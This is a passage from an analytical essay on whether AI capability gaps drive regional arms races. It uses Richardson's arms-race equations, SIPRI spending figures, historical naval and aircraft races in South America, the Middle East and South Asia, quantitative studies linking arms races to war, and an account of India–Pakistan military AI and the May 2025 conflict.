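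*x* = (*ng* + *ah*)/(*mn* − *ab*)

*y* = (*bg* + *mh*)/(*mn* − *ab*)

If two unequal states have *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 and the other four coefficients equal to 1, North settles at 2.5 and South at 3. South reacts more strongly than North, perhaps because it has more to lose. Biologists call this effect of unequal stakes the life-dinner principle, because a fox chases a rabbit for its dinner while the rabbit runs for its life.

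Then a patron starts paying part of South's bill, which makes arms less of a burden and lowers *n*.

| South's restraint (*n*) | What North adds, in the end, for each extra unit it acquires (*ab*/*mn*) | North's level | South's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no subsidy) | 0.40 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.45 | 0.89 | 19 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | No stable level | No stable level |

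Halving South's restraint multiplies its arms by six and North's by four, even though North received no subsidy and its attitudes did not change. Cuts have a much larger effect when restraint is already low. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 adds about one unit to North's arms, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.45 adds nine. A supplier state that has helped one neighbour before without trouble could therefore be badly surprised by the effect of slightly more help.

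A stable build-up can also look like a runaway one for a long time. If the coefficients are yearly rates and *n* drops from 1 to 0.5, North reaches only about 6 after ten years and South about 11. South's arms have then grown by nearly 14% a year on average and North's by 9%, so South would pass Wallace's threshold and North would narrowly miss it, though both are approaching a stable level. With *n* at 0.4, where the build-up never ends, North would be at about 8 and South at about 16 after the same ten years. An intelligence service working from rough estimates might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

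Richardson also concluded that if *ab* is greater than *mn*, an arms race can start even when both grievances are negative, provided both states already have enough arms to frighten each other. He suspected that much of what people call aggression is defensive.

Richardson also considered a version of the model in which each state reacts to the difference between the two levels and not to the other's total. This may be the more natural assumption for an AI capability gap. It always leads to a stable level, however strong the reactions, because a state that only wants to keep up stops once it has caught up. Richardson thought this version inadequate because arms races do occur. They may occur because states often want more than parity. Before the First World War, for example, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. If two neighbours each insisted on having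 20% more compute than the other, they could never both be satisfied, and if neither cared much about the cost, they would keep buying for ever.

### What the equations leave out

Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, similarly objects that states in such models never choose anything. In his own model, they choose whether to build and whether to attack. Two equal states may then stop building once they have enough arms that neither would gain much advantage from a sudden build-up. A government that thinks ahead might also refuse to start a build-up it expects its rival to match.

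The model also has no budget limit. It assumes restraint increases smoothly with the level of arms, but a real finance ministry can run out of money. The model also handles quality poorly, because spending measures what a state paid rather than what it got. Two armies with the same AI budget could have very different abilities, and an army with a flat budget could become much stronger as good AI models get cheaper to run.

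Smith describes a deeper objection, from the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator. If a military technology brings increasing returns, so that each addition is worth more than the last, there may be several levels at which the two sides' arms could settle, and arms control might move them from a high level to a low one. The weaker state would also have good reason to look for a different weapon instead of adopting the leader's chosen technology. AI may well bring increasing returns, since a state that has trained a good targeting model can copy it to each additional drone at almost no cost.

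The model's most serious omission for AI is probably secrecy. Each state in the model knows the other's level exactly, but a real government can only estimate how much compute its neighbour has. Suppose North wrongly believes that South has twice the arms it really has. This has the same effect as doubling *a*, so the two states in the original example would settle at 10 and 9 instead of 2.5 and 3. If South also made the same mistake about North, *ab* would be 1.6 and there would be no stable level. Mutual overestimation can therefore turn a mild rivalry into an endless build-up without a subsidy or either side becoming more hostile.

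Smith notes that three countries can have an unstable arms race together even if each pair would be stable alone. India arms against China as well as Pakistan, so an account of only India and Pakistan could be misleading.

The evidence for the model is thin. Richardson tested it on the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, whose combined total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases fitted his prediction very well, but he had only four of them. Smith adds that purely domestic pressures could produce the same pattern, as could both sides reacting to a third party. Military spending in India and Pakistan fitted equations of this type fairly well between 1962 and 1997, but stopped fitting them at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. The model is more useful for seeing how a subsidy or a false estimate could matter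 than for forecasting what any two governments will spend.

### Scharre's objection

Scharre thinks the phrase "AI arms race" is wrong even for the United States and China. His first reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz compares to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a missile. It has uses in every industry, and most spending on it has nothing to do with weapons. Scharre expects the largest long-run advantages to come from civilian uses that raise productivity.

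His other reason is that military spending on AI is low. Bloomberg Government identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7% of the total. Private companies spent much more, but mostly not on weapons, so including them would make the competition look even less like an arms race.

Horowitz's comparison is a good reason not to count every chip in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai as a weapon, but a weaker reason for neighbours to relax. Scharre himself notes that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but grew only 7% in Russia, and that such industrial leads later became military ones. Military planners could reasonably fear a neighbour's civilian AI for the same reason, even though no definition of an arms race would include it.

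A bigger weakness of the spending argument is that it is based on AI's share of the budget, while Wallace's test is about growth. Spending that starts very small can grow very fast without noticeably changing the total. Suppose Pakistan spent 0.7% of its military budget on AI, as the United States did in 2020, or about $83 million. If it doubled the amount every year for three years, it would be spending about $670 million. That would be an extraordinary increase, but AI would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of the whole budget in the first year and less than three in the last.

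Kempkey and colleagues take the opposite view to Scharre's, arguing that arms-race dynamics in military AI are already observable and that smaller wars speed them up by showing which systems work and spreading them to other armies. They point to an exchange of military knowledge between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is decent evidence that armies copy one another, but copying an ally is different from reacting to a rival, and "dynamics" is a much weaker standard than the one Wallace set.

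Scharre is concerned about the label partly because he fears that officials who believe they are in a race will field systems before testing them properly. Under time pressure while developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, the US military carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, saying that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment between people and machines. A regional power with fewer test ranges and engineers would probably find it even easier to justify skipping tests.

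### Regional spending in 2025

Scharre was writing in 2021, mainly about the superpowers. Military budget figures from SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute, allow a rough version of his test for regional rivals. All changes below are adjusted for inflation.

| Rivals | Spending in 2025 | Change in 2025 | Average yearly change, 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India / Pakistan | $92.1bn / $11.9bn | +8.9% / +11% | +3.7% / +2.0% |
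| Israel / Iran | $48.3bn / $7.4bn | −4.9% / −5.6% | +9.2% / −0.1% |
| Saudi Arabia / Iran | $83.2bn / $7.4bn | +1.4% / −5.6% | +1.3% / −0.1% |
| Turkey / Greece | $30.0bn / $8.4bn | +7.2% / +5.6% | +7.6% / +3.4% |
| Algeria / Morocco | $25.4bn / $6.3bn | +11% / +6.6% | +7.3% / not given |

No pair had growth above 10% on both sides, either in 2025 or on average over the decade. India and Pakistan came closest in 2025, when both were responding to their conflict that May. India raised its budget for military aircraft 50% above the planned amount, and Pakistan ordered aircraft and missiles from China. But one year of replacing and adding equipment after a conflict is weak evidence of an arms race, particularly as Pakistan's spending had grown by only 2% a year over the decade.

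Algeria and Morocco may be better candidates for an arms race than Greece and Turkey. SIPRI attributes both North African countries' military spending largely to the tension between them, and a quarter of Algeria's government spending now goes to its military. SIPRI attributes the growth in Turkey's military spending above all to investment in its domestic arms industry, but also to operations in Iraq, Somalia and Syria, and does not mention Greece as a cause.

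Israel's spending almost doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing by about 25% a year. That is as fast as anything Wallace had in mind, but Israel was fighting a war in Gaza and Iran's official budget was shrinking. Iran's figures are particularly hard to interpret. Its 2025 budget gave 50% more to the state company that makes its drones and 44% more to the one that makes its ballistic missiles. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, as budget allocations usually aren't, inflation of 42% reduces the real increases to about 6% and 1%. However, Iran pays for part of its drone and missile programmes outside the budget, often with oil revenue, so the true increase could be much larger. SIPRI has no usable current total for the UAE.

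None of these numbers isolates AI. No public series appears to show what India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Saudi Arabia or Turkey spends on military AI from year to year, and SIPRI does not name AI as a cause of the spending increases in any of these countries. Commercial estimates in RankmyAI's *The Military AI Landscape in 2026* (2026) put the world market for military AI at $10–11 billion in 2025, less than 0.4% of world military spending. These estimates are very rough because there is no agreed line between military AI and ordinary military software.

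Private investment has grown abnormally fast. Bego reports that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. But Americans and Europeans are mostly not arming against each other, so this growth lacks the rivalry that an arms race requires.

The published figures show no AI arms race among regional powers, so Scharre's conclusion still holds for them. However, the figures would probably look much the same if a race were in its early stages.

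### Drones, cyber tools and speed

Before 1914 Britain and Germany competed in steel, chemicals and much else, but their arms race was in battleships. States could similarly compete in AI while their arms races are in particular kinds of forces. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a collection of articles in the journal *Geopolitics*, argues that there are several overlapping arms races that AI intensifies, including in air, cyber and nuclear forces, rather than one AI arms race.

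Drones are the easiest of these to test for an arms race, because people can count them and most military ones have an obvious purpose. India and Pakistan both used them in May 2025. Ragab reports that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are developing autonomous vessels, and that Israel has an autonomous drone called the Golden Eagle. Showing that a drone race exists would require several years of purchase records from both sides of a rivalry, with signs that each side's orders followed the other's. Growth alone is weak evidence in a new category, because an army that goes from 10 drones to 40 has quadrupled its fleet but still has few drones.

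The two sides of a race also don't have to buy the same thing. Smith mentions the long contest between castle builders and the makers of siege equipment. A modern version might begin when one army buys drones and its neighbour buys jammers to cut the drones' link to their pilots. The first army then needs AI that can steer a drone without a pilot, and the neighbour needs guns or interceptors that can bring it down. In that case AI would have entered the race as a response to jamming, and most of the money would still go on airframes, radios and ammunition.

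An arms race in cyber tools could be very hard to detect. Unlike drones, which accumulate in a warehouse, an attack on a piece of software may stop working the day the manufacturer fixes the flaw. Two neighbours could therefore work as fast as they can to replace lost tools without either stockpile growing. Budgets would not reveal much either, because AI has made such attacks so cheap to build. Better evidence would be how quickly each side found new ways in after losing the old ones, but intelligence agencies try hardest to hide this.

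Scharre accepts one kind of AI arms race, which he calls an "arms race in speed". He borrows this sense of the term from biology, where predators and prey keep adapting to each other. If one army lets machines make more of its decisions in order to react faster, its rival may feel obliged to do the same, until events move too quickly for either government to control. He compares this to stock markets, where automated trading has helped cause sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading for a few minutes when prices move too fast, but hostile neighbours have no regulator above them. A missile fired by one may also reach the other within minutes, so they could be more tempted to automate than the superpowers are. Handing a decision to software that an army already owns costs almost nothing, so the change would not appear even in a perfect record of military spending.

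## Regional arms races of the past

Argentina, Egypt and Pakistan could not build their own battleships, jet bombers or tanks, just as most states today cannot make their own AI chips. They bought these weapons abroad, and their neighbours looked for suppliers too. Of the four races below, two ended in war, one ended in a treaty, and one stopped mainly because the money and then the supply ran out.

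| Race | Who took the lead | Main suppliers | How the rivals answered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Chile, 1887–1902 | Chile, then Argentina | British, French and Italian shipyards | Each ordered slightly better ships | A treaty with naval limits and a British arbitrator |
| Brazil, Argentina and Chile, 1907–14 | Brazil | British yards for Brazil and Chile, American yards for Argentina | Argentina and Chile ordered two battleships each | Debt, a mutiny and the First World War |
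| Egypt and Israel, 1955–56 | Egypt, on paper | Czechoslovakia for Egypt, France for Israel | Israel bought French jets and tanks | War in October 1956 |
| Pakistan and India, 1954–65 | Pakistan, in quality | The United States for Pakistan; Britain, France and later the Soviet Union for India | India bought from several countries | War in 1965 and an American embargo |

### Argentina and Chile

Argentina and Chile both claimed Patagonia and nearly fought over it in 1878. Chile then defeated Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific and ended the war with probably the strongest navy in the Americas. In 1887 it set aside £3.1 million for a battleship, two cruisers and two torpedo boats. Argentina had more ships, but they were smaller and had less experienced crews. It ordered two battleships in 1888, and for more than a decade each navy tried to make its next ship slightly better than its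 rival's last one.

European shipyards were willing to supply both sides. Some yards started building cruisers without a customer and sold them half-finished, so a navy with cash could change the balance much faster by buying one than by ordering a new ship. Argentina pulled ahead after 1895 by buying four armoured cruisers from Italy. Orders sometimes came so close together that historians can't tell who was reacting to whom. In April 1896 both countries ordered an armoured cruiser, and possibly neither was responding to the other.

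When war looked imminent in 1898, Argentina and Chile agreed to let Britain decide the Patagonian boundary. Tensions eased only briefly, because the arbitration dragged on and neither side had promised to stop buying ships. By 1901 Argentina had ordered two more Italian cruisers, and Chile had used part of its gold reserve to order two battleships from Britain. The British government feared that a war would disrupt its trade with both countries, so it pushed for a broader settlement. This led Argentina and Chile to sign the Pacts of May in Santiago on 28 May 1902.

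*La Paz Chileno-Arjentina*, a pamphlet printed in Santiago that year, reprints the texts. The two countries agreed in a general arbitration treaty to submit to the British government any dispute they could not settle themselves, unless it affected their constitutions. Either country could call in the arbitrator if they failed to agree on terms, and Switzerland would take over if either broke off friendly relations with Britain. The arbitrator had no way to enforce a ruling, so compliance depended on the honour of the two nations.

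A separate agreement limited their navies:

- Both countries gave up the warships they had under construction and promised to reduce their fleets within a year to a "discreta equivalencia", or reasonable equivalence.
- For five years, neither could expand its navy without giving the other 18 months' notice.
- The limits did not cover coastal fortifications or vessels used only to defend ports, such as submarines.
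- Neither could sell its surplus ships to a country that had an unresolved dispute with either of them.

The negotiators exempted submarines, which they considered purely defensive, but twelve years later German submarines were sinking British cruisers in the North Sea.

The negotiators did not define equivalence, but either side could take a disagreement about it to the arbitrator. In July they added that neither country had to sell ships it already owned and could disarm some instead. Each could keep the fleet it needed in its own waters, Chile in the Pacific and Argentina in the Atlantic and the River Plate. Even so, five or six Chilean deputies held up the agreements for weeks before their chamber approved the naval limits by 53 votes to 13.

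Selling warships abroad made it cheaper for Chile and Argentina to keep their treaty. Britain bought Chile's two unfinished battleships, and Japan bought Argentina's two cruisers. The rivals also partly disarmed three older ships.

The pacts ended the race, but British mediation may be only part of the reason, since both governments could hardly afford to continue. Argentina had bought more than £4.5 million worth of ships between 1890 and 1898, largely with foreign loans, and at one point banks refused to lend Chile any more until it settled its quarrel with Argentina. Argentina's president, Julio Roca, and the American envoy in Buenos Aires both thought the race ended because the two countries' credit had deteriorated.

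### The South American dreadnoughts

The naval limits applied only to Argentina and Chile. Brazil was getting rich from coffee and rubber, and in 1904 its congress approved a large naval programme. Two years later Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had so many heavy guns that it made older battleships obsolete. Brazil scrapped the three smaller battleships it had just begun and ordered three dreadnoughts instead. Only Britain and the United States had started building such ships earlier. Brazil's leaders wanted international standing as well as security. Their order was so ambitious that foreign newspapers suspected Brazil was buying the ships for another country.

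In 1906 Argentina's foreign minister warned that any one of the battleships Brazil was then planning could destroy the entire Argentine and Chilean fleets. After Brazil switched to a larger design, Argentina and Chile cancelled the remaining months of their own naval limits.

Argentina also considered attacking. In June 1908 the next foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, proposed to demand one of Brazil's two unfinished dreadnoughts and to invade Rio de Janeiro if Brazil did not agree within eight days. This closely fits the theory of preventive war, because the ships were still in British yards and Argentina's army and navy ministers thought Rio was defenceless without them. But someone leaked the plan to the press, the public objected to borrowing large sums for a war, and Zeballos resigned. Argentina then offered to buy one of the ships, and when Brazil declined, the Argentine senate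 approved £14 million for Argentina's own naval programme.

The supplier states gave mixed signals. The British ambassador in Rio called the Brazilian order "an embodiment of national vanity", but much of the Admiralty liked such exports because foreign customers paid for extra British shipbuilding capacity. The US government tried and failed to persuade Brazil to cancel its ships, but soon afterwards American diplomats worked hard to win the Argentine order for American shipyards. They succeeded, and President Taft later boasted about it. Chile ordered its own two dreadnoughts from the British firm Armstrong in 1911.

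Argentina's contract included an option on a third ship in case Brazil went ahead with its third. The option let Argentina respond to Brazilian restraint as well as expansion, like the reaction term in Richardson's equations. When Brazil stopped work on its third dreadnought at the end of 1910, Argentina let the option lapse. But a few months later, Brazil ordered a new design.

Brazil struggled to operate its new dreadnoughts. In November 1910, within a year of the first delivery, the crews of both ships mutinied over flogging. Most of the sailors were black or of mixed race, and nearly all the officers were white. Congress granted the mutineers an amnesty, and the navy removed essential parts of the guns in case of another revolt. By 1912 the turrets and boilers were rusting, and an Armstrong agent estimated that repairs would cost £700,000. Argentina and Chile continued to build ships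 to match Brazil's fleet, even though it could barely operate.

Brazil then earned less from coffee and rubber, and in December 1913 it sold its unfinished third dreadnought to the Ottoman Empire. When the First World War began, Britain seized that ship before the Ottomans could collect it. Britain also bought the two dreadnoughts that Armstrong was building for Chile, but treated Chile more politely because it needed Chilean nitrates for explosives. The war made it practically impossible to buy large warships abroad. Argentina received its two dreadnoughts only because it had ordered them from the United States, which was still neutral.

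Argentina, Brazil and Chile never went to war over their dreadnought race, but this is poor evidence that the ships deterred anyone, because Argentina elected a president in 1910 who wanted to end the race and Brazil could not pay for more ships. Argentina and Brazil later had a nuclear rivalry, which they settled by inspecting each other's nuclear sites.

### The Middle East, 1950–56

In 1950 the United States, Britain and France tried to prevent an arms race between Israel and its Arab neighbours, which had signed armistices the year before. Most of these states looked to the West for heavy weapons. In the Tripartite Declaration of 25 May, the three governments said they would sell each country only what it needed for internal security, self-defence and its part in defending the region. They also promised to act against any state that prepared to cross the armistice lines. From 1952 they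 compared their planned sales in a joint committee. The US Congress later tried something similar with a fixed ratio of military aid to Greece and Turkey.

Such an arrangement works only if every member keeps to it and no outsider offers to sell. Neither condition lasted.

In February 1955 an Israeli raid on Gaza killed nearly forty Egyptian soldiers, and Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, later said it had convinced him he needed better weapons. Iraq, Egypt's main rival for leadership of the Arab world, was already receiving American arms. The United States was willing to sell to Egypt too, but on terms of payment and supervision that Nasser would not accept. On 27 September 1955 he announced that Egypt would buy arms from Czechoslovakia, which was acting for the Soviet Union and would accept cotton as payment. Czechoslovakia had been one of Israel's most important arms suppliers in 1948.

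Accounts of the deal's size differ. It probably included around 100 MiG-15 fighters, several dozen jet bombers and some 200 tanks, which would give Egypt a large lead over Israel in modern jets. Israel asked the United States for weapons, but the Eisenhower administration did not want to become its main supplier. France was more willing, because it resented Nasser's support for the rebels in French Algeria. It sold Israel a few jets with the knowledge of its two partners in maintaining the regional balance, then broke their shared rules in June 1956 by secretly agreeing to sell many more, along with tanks.

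Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956 under a secret plan with Britain and France, which wanted to reverse Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal that July. Israel's own reasons included guerrilla raids from Gaza and Egypt's blockade of the Straits of Tiran, Israel's sea route to Asia and East Africa. Israel also feared that Egypt would attack once Egyptian forces had learned to use their Soviet weapons.

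That last fear is a good example of Fearon's commitment problem. The delay between buying the weapons and being able to use them gave Israel time to act. The political scientists Jack Levy and Joseph Gochal consider this preventive motive the main reason for Israel's decision.

The timing complicates their argument. Israel had the most reason to attack in the winter of 1955–56, when the Egyptians had hardly begun training. David Ben-Gurion, who was about to return as prime minister, ordered plans for an operation to open the straits in October 1955, but the cabinet decided against it in December. Israel went to war only when it had French jets and two great powers on its side, which improved its chances and reduced its likely losses. The historian Motti Golani also argues that Moshe Dayan, the army's chief of staff, and others had been looking for a war for reasons that went beyond the arms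 deal. The deal probably made Israel much more willing to fight, but it still needed allies before it would go to war.

In 1956, Israel overran most of Sinai in about a week. Egypt still had too few trained crews for much of its new equipment, so the lead that had frightened Israel was largely unusable. Under American pressure, Israel withdrew by March 1957, after gaining access to the Straits of Tiran and a UN force on the border. The Soviet Union replaced Egypt's losses, the arms race resumed, and the two countries fought again in 1967.

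### American arms for Pakistan

The United States began arming Pakistan in 1954, mainly to contain the Soviet Union. Pakistan's leaders were much more worried about India, and the weapons could be used against either. President Eisenhower wrote to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, promising that the United States would act if Pakistan used them for aggression. He offered India arms too, but Nehru refused. Before many weapons had reached Pakistan, Nehru said that the American aid had changed the whole context of the dispute over Kashmir, and he became less willing to hold the promised vote on the territory's future.

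The United States agreed to equip five and a half Pakistani divisions. By 1965 it had provided, by most estimates, well over $1 billion in military and related aid, including Patton tanks, about 100 Sabre jets and a squadron of supersonic Starfighters. India's forces remained much larger, but Pakistan had better equipment in several categories.

India responded mostly by buying weapons abroad. Britain sold it tanks, fighters, bombers and an aircraft carrier, and France sold it more fighters. When the United States would not sell it the Starfighter, India turned to the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1962 to supply MiG-21 fighters and let India manufacture them. This gave India another supplier and the beginnings of its own production, though few of the aircraft were ready by 1965.

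India's military spending rose most in response to China. It stayed near 2% of national income through the 1950s, then roughly doubled after China defeated India in a border war in 1962. The build-up against China also made Pakistan less safe. The United States and Britain then sent India weapons as well. This alarmed Pakistan, which moved closer to China.

In August 1965 Pakistan sent fighters into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping to start an uprising, and by September the two armies were at war. The shifting military balance seems to have influenced Pakistan's decision. Its foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had urged President Ayub Khan to act while Pakistan still had an advantage in equipment, before India finished expanding its forces. Pakistan's leaders also expected Kashmiris to join the fighters, and India looked weak after Nehru's death and fighting earlier that year. Pakistan's American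 weapons made a short war look winnable, but Pakistan would have had little reason to fight one without the dispute over Kashmir.

Pakistan used its American tanks against India, despite Eisenhower's assurance. Washington responded with an arms embargo on both countries, which hurt Pakistan far more because its forces depended on American ammunition and spare parts. Pakistan then made China its main supplier, and India relied increasingly on the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues write that the two countries now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. This claim is hard to reconcile with their 1971 war, when the Soviet Union backed India under a new friendship treaty, and the United States and China both supported Pakistan.

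### How often arms races end in war

Four cases can't establish how dangerous arms races are, particularly as historians tend to remember the dramatic ones. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) compared 99 serious disputes between major powers to see which became wars. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute, then multiplied the two rates. The product was meant to be high only if both sides were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) ended in war, compared with 3 (4%) of the other 71.

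Critics found several problems with Wallace's arms race index, which multiplied the two sides' growth rates. This does not reliably exclude one-sided build-ups, since growth of 50% on one side and 2% on the other gives the same product as 10% on both. Wallace had also split the world wars into pairs of opponents and counted each pair separately, although their decisions to fight were closely linked, and these pairs supplied most of his evidence. He never published the index values, so others could not reproduce them.

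In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and changed the index. He found that only 3 of the 12 disputes preceded by a mutual build-up became wars (25%), compared with 10 of the other 74 (about 14%). In such a small sample, chance could easily explain the difference. Almost 77% of the wars began without a preceding mutual build-up.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested the competing measures on several sets of disputes. With each one, she found a positive and statistically significant link between arming and war, even after excluding the disputed pairs from the world wars. In one test, which used Diehl's measure on 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war (26%), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8%). The effect is substantial but much smaller than Wallace's. Sample also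 found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as harmless were between countries that went to war within five years. An arms race may therefore raise the risk of war even if the next crisis passes peacefully.

A correlation like this does not prove that the weapons caused the wars, because states that hate each other may be more likely both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Suppose there are 50 disputes between bitter rivals, each with a 30% chance of war, and 200 between milder ones, each with a 6% chance, whether or not the states had been racing. If the bitter rivals had been racing before 40 of their disputes and the milder ones before 10 of theirs, about 25% of the disputes after a race would end in war, against 7% of the rest. These rates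 are very close to Sample's, although the arms races in the example caused none of the wars.

Starting from a list of disputes also creates a bias in the other direction, because the list omits any arms race that deterred two states from starting a dispute. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this by starting from pairs of states that regarded each other as rivals between 1816 and 1993, and identifying their arms races independently of any dispute. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arming deterred conflict. The result held when Gibler and colleagues modelled separately how disputes begin and how they become wars, to try to rule out hostility as the common cause of arming and conflict. A statistical model can only partly do this, because hostility is hard to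 measure and may be what makes both governments arm in a particular year.

In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found that arms races mostly occur between states that are already rivals, and they tied the danger of war to that rivalry. If they are right, a modest build-up between old enemies deserves attention, while two friendly states that arm quickly have little to worry about.

Most of this research concerned great powers, but *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) extended it to smaller states. Mutual build-ups raised the chance of war in disputes between two minor states, as they did between two major ones, but not in disputes between a major and a minor state. Disputes over territory, a concern for neighbours with contested borders, were much more likely to escalate under almost all conditions. After 1945, the link between build-ups and war disappeared among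 the major powers and changed considerably among the others, plausibly in part because of nuclear weapons. The older data may therefore exaggerate the danger for a pair such as India and Pakistan.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The Tripartite Declaration is a fairly close parallel to controls on AI chips. A few friendly suppliers could keep two neighbours roughly equal as long as nobody else could sell similar equipment. China makes too few chips to undermine chip controls the way Czechoslovakia undermined the declaration by selling arms to Egypt in 1955, but that may change. Such an arrangement already cannot work for AI that is adequate but not the most advanced, because anyone can download open-weight models.

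In all four cases the buyers also had trouble paying for their purchases or turning them into usable forces. Brazil's crews mutinied, and Egypt's pilots were still in training when the war began. A neighbour that counts only chips could similarly overestimate a rival that lacks engineers. But the financial limits that helped end the South American races would restrain some AI buyers much less. Abu Dhabi can afford to keep buying chips for a long time, and a poorer state can keep downloading models that others paid to train.

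Warships were far easier to count than AI capabilities are. A naval attaché could visit a shipyard, and a ship could belong to only one fleet at a time. Governments still made mistakes, as in 1909, when Britain's navy minister warned that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts in 1911, four more than previously expected. The extra ships were not ready by then. Argentina and Chile could settle for rough equivalence because each could see what the other had. Rivals today would struggle to agree on equivalent amounts of compute because either might be renting more abroad.

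AI also advances faster than navies did. Brazil's first dreadnought took nearly three years to build, which gave Argentina time to negotiate, order its own ships and plan an invasion. Advance notice might still be useful for large data centres, which are slow to build too. But if recent growth continued, the rate at which the world adds AI compute would almost quadruple during the 18 months' notice that the Pacts of May required. That notice would be nearly useless for models, because open models catch up with the best closed ones in much less time.

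Perhaps the biggest difference is that an AI developer can cut off access to a closed model within hours, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. Armstrong could not disable a battleship once it had left the yard, so Britain had to take the Chilean and Ottoman ships while they were still there. The American embargo of 1965 worked more slowly, as Pakistan used up its ammunition and spare parts. An AI supplier could restrain a client in the middle of a crisis, but it could also create a sudden capability gap by accident. If an army relied on a closed model to watch its border and then lost access, its neighbour might see a brief chance to attack. A cautious general staff would therefore keep a weaker open model ready on its own machines, much as India protected itself by buying from several countries.

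## India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have a wide AI capability gap, a disputed border and about 360 nuclear warheads between them, so they should provide some evidence of whether such gaps push neighbours into arms races and then wars. *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* (Mirza and Mujahid, 2025) reports that the Global AI Index ranks India 10th and Pakistan 76th. Yet their four-day conflict in May 2025 started with a terrorist attack, and Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft on the first night despite its lower ranking.

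### Military AI and its suppliers

India's defence ministry created a Defence AI Council in 2019 to move projects out of the laboratory, and in 2022 it promised 25 military AI products by 2024. Mirza and Mujahid count 140 AI-based surveillance systems along India's borders with Pakistan and China and more than 30 AI projects in the navy, but they concede that India has been slow to build AI into its weapons.

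Pakistan's air force opened an AI centre in 2020, and its army added a centre for emerging technologies in 2022. The air force is also working on "cognitive electronic warfare", which uses machine learning to recognise enemy signals and choose how to jam them. The evidence that this works is thin. Mirza and Mujahid rely on one Indian analyst for its use in 2019, and write only that "it is believed" to have been effective in 2025.

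Lists of AI projects like Mirza and Mujahid's make India and Pakistan look more advanced than they probably are. They count a device that compresses telephone speech, using a technique from the 1970s, as part of India's AI work. They also describe Pakistan's Shaheen-III ballistic missile as equipped with AI, without explaining what the AI does.

It is much easier to establish who supplies the weapons:

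| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Israel (Harpy, Harop, Heron), its own industry | China (Wing Loong II, CH-4), Turkey (Akinci, Songar), its own industry |
| Fighters and their missiles | France (Rafale, SCALP), Russia (Su-30) | China (J-10C, PL-15), the United States (F-16) |
| Air defence | Russia (S-400), Israel, its own industry | China (HQ-9, HQ-17AE) |

American help to India with AI has so far produced more agreements than deliveries. The two governments have a Defence AI Dialogue, and India ordered 31 armed MQ-9B drones in 2024, but the first are not due until about 2029.

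Both countries have cyber units. Security companies have tracked hacking groups on each side for years, including Transparent Tribe, which they link to Pakistan, and SideWinder, which they link to India. These groups mostly spy, and there is much less public evidence that either country can do lasting damage to the other's power grid or banks.

### Drones and missiles in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 10 May, which American diplomats helped arrange.

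Both governments made claims that outsiders could not confirm. Most of this table relies on the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), one of the more careful attempts to separate those claims from the evidence.

| | Supported by outside evidence | Claimed by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Indian aircraft | Up to four lost on 7 May | Pakistan says six, and some Pakistani writers say seven |
| Pakistani drones | Attacks on two nights from 7 May, with little visible damage | Pakistan denied launching any before the night of 9–10 May |
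| Indian drones | Attacks on Pakistani air defences with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones | India says it knocked out two radars, and Pakistan says it shot down 77 drones |
| Jamming | Very little | India says it jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences, and Pakistan says it sent Indian missiles off course |

The figure of seven aircraft comes from Ahmad (2026), writing for a Pakistani air-power think tank. The Indian claim about jamming comes from PIB, the government's press office, which also says the air force completed its mission in 23 minutes.

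Pakistan used drones partly to avoid risking its aircraft against India's S-400 missiles, according to The Cipher Brief's *Here's why the next clash between India and Pakistan*. Many were cheap models that may have served only to clutter Indian radar screens. India's drones did somewhat better, since Pakistan admitted that one attack had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the number of air-defence systems knocked out "almost negligible" compared with the number of drones launched. It predicts that the next conflict will open with long-range missiles that home in on radars.

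The Harpy finds radars by their signals and can attack them without a human choosing the target. It dates from around 1990, so a state does not need a large supply of modern chips to use autonomous weapons.

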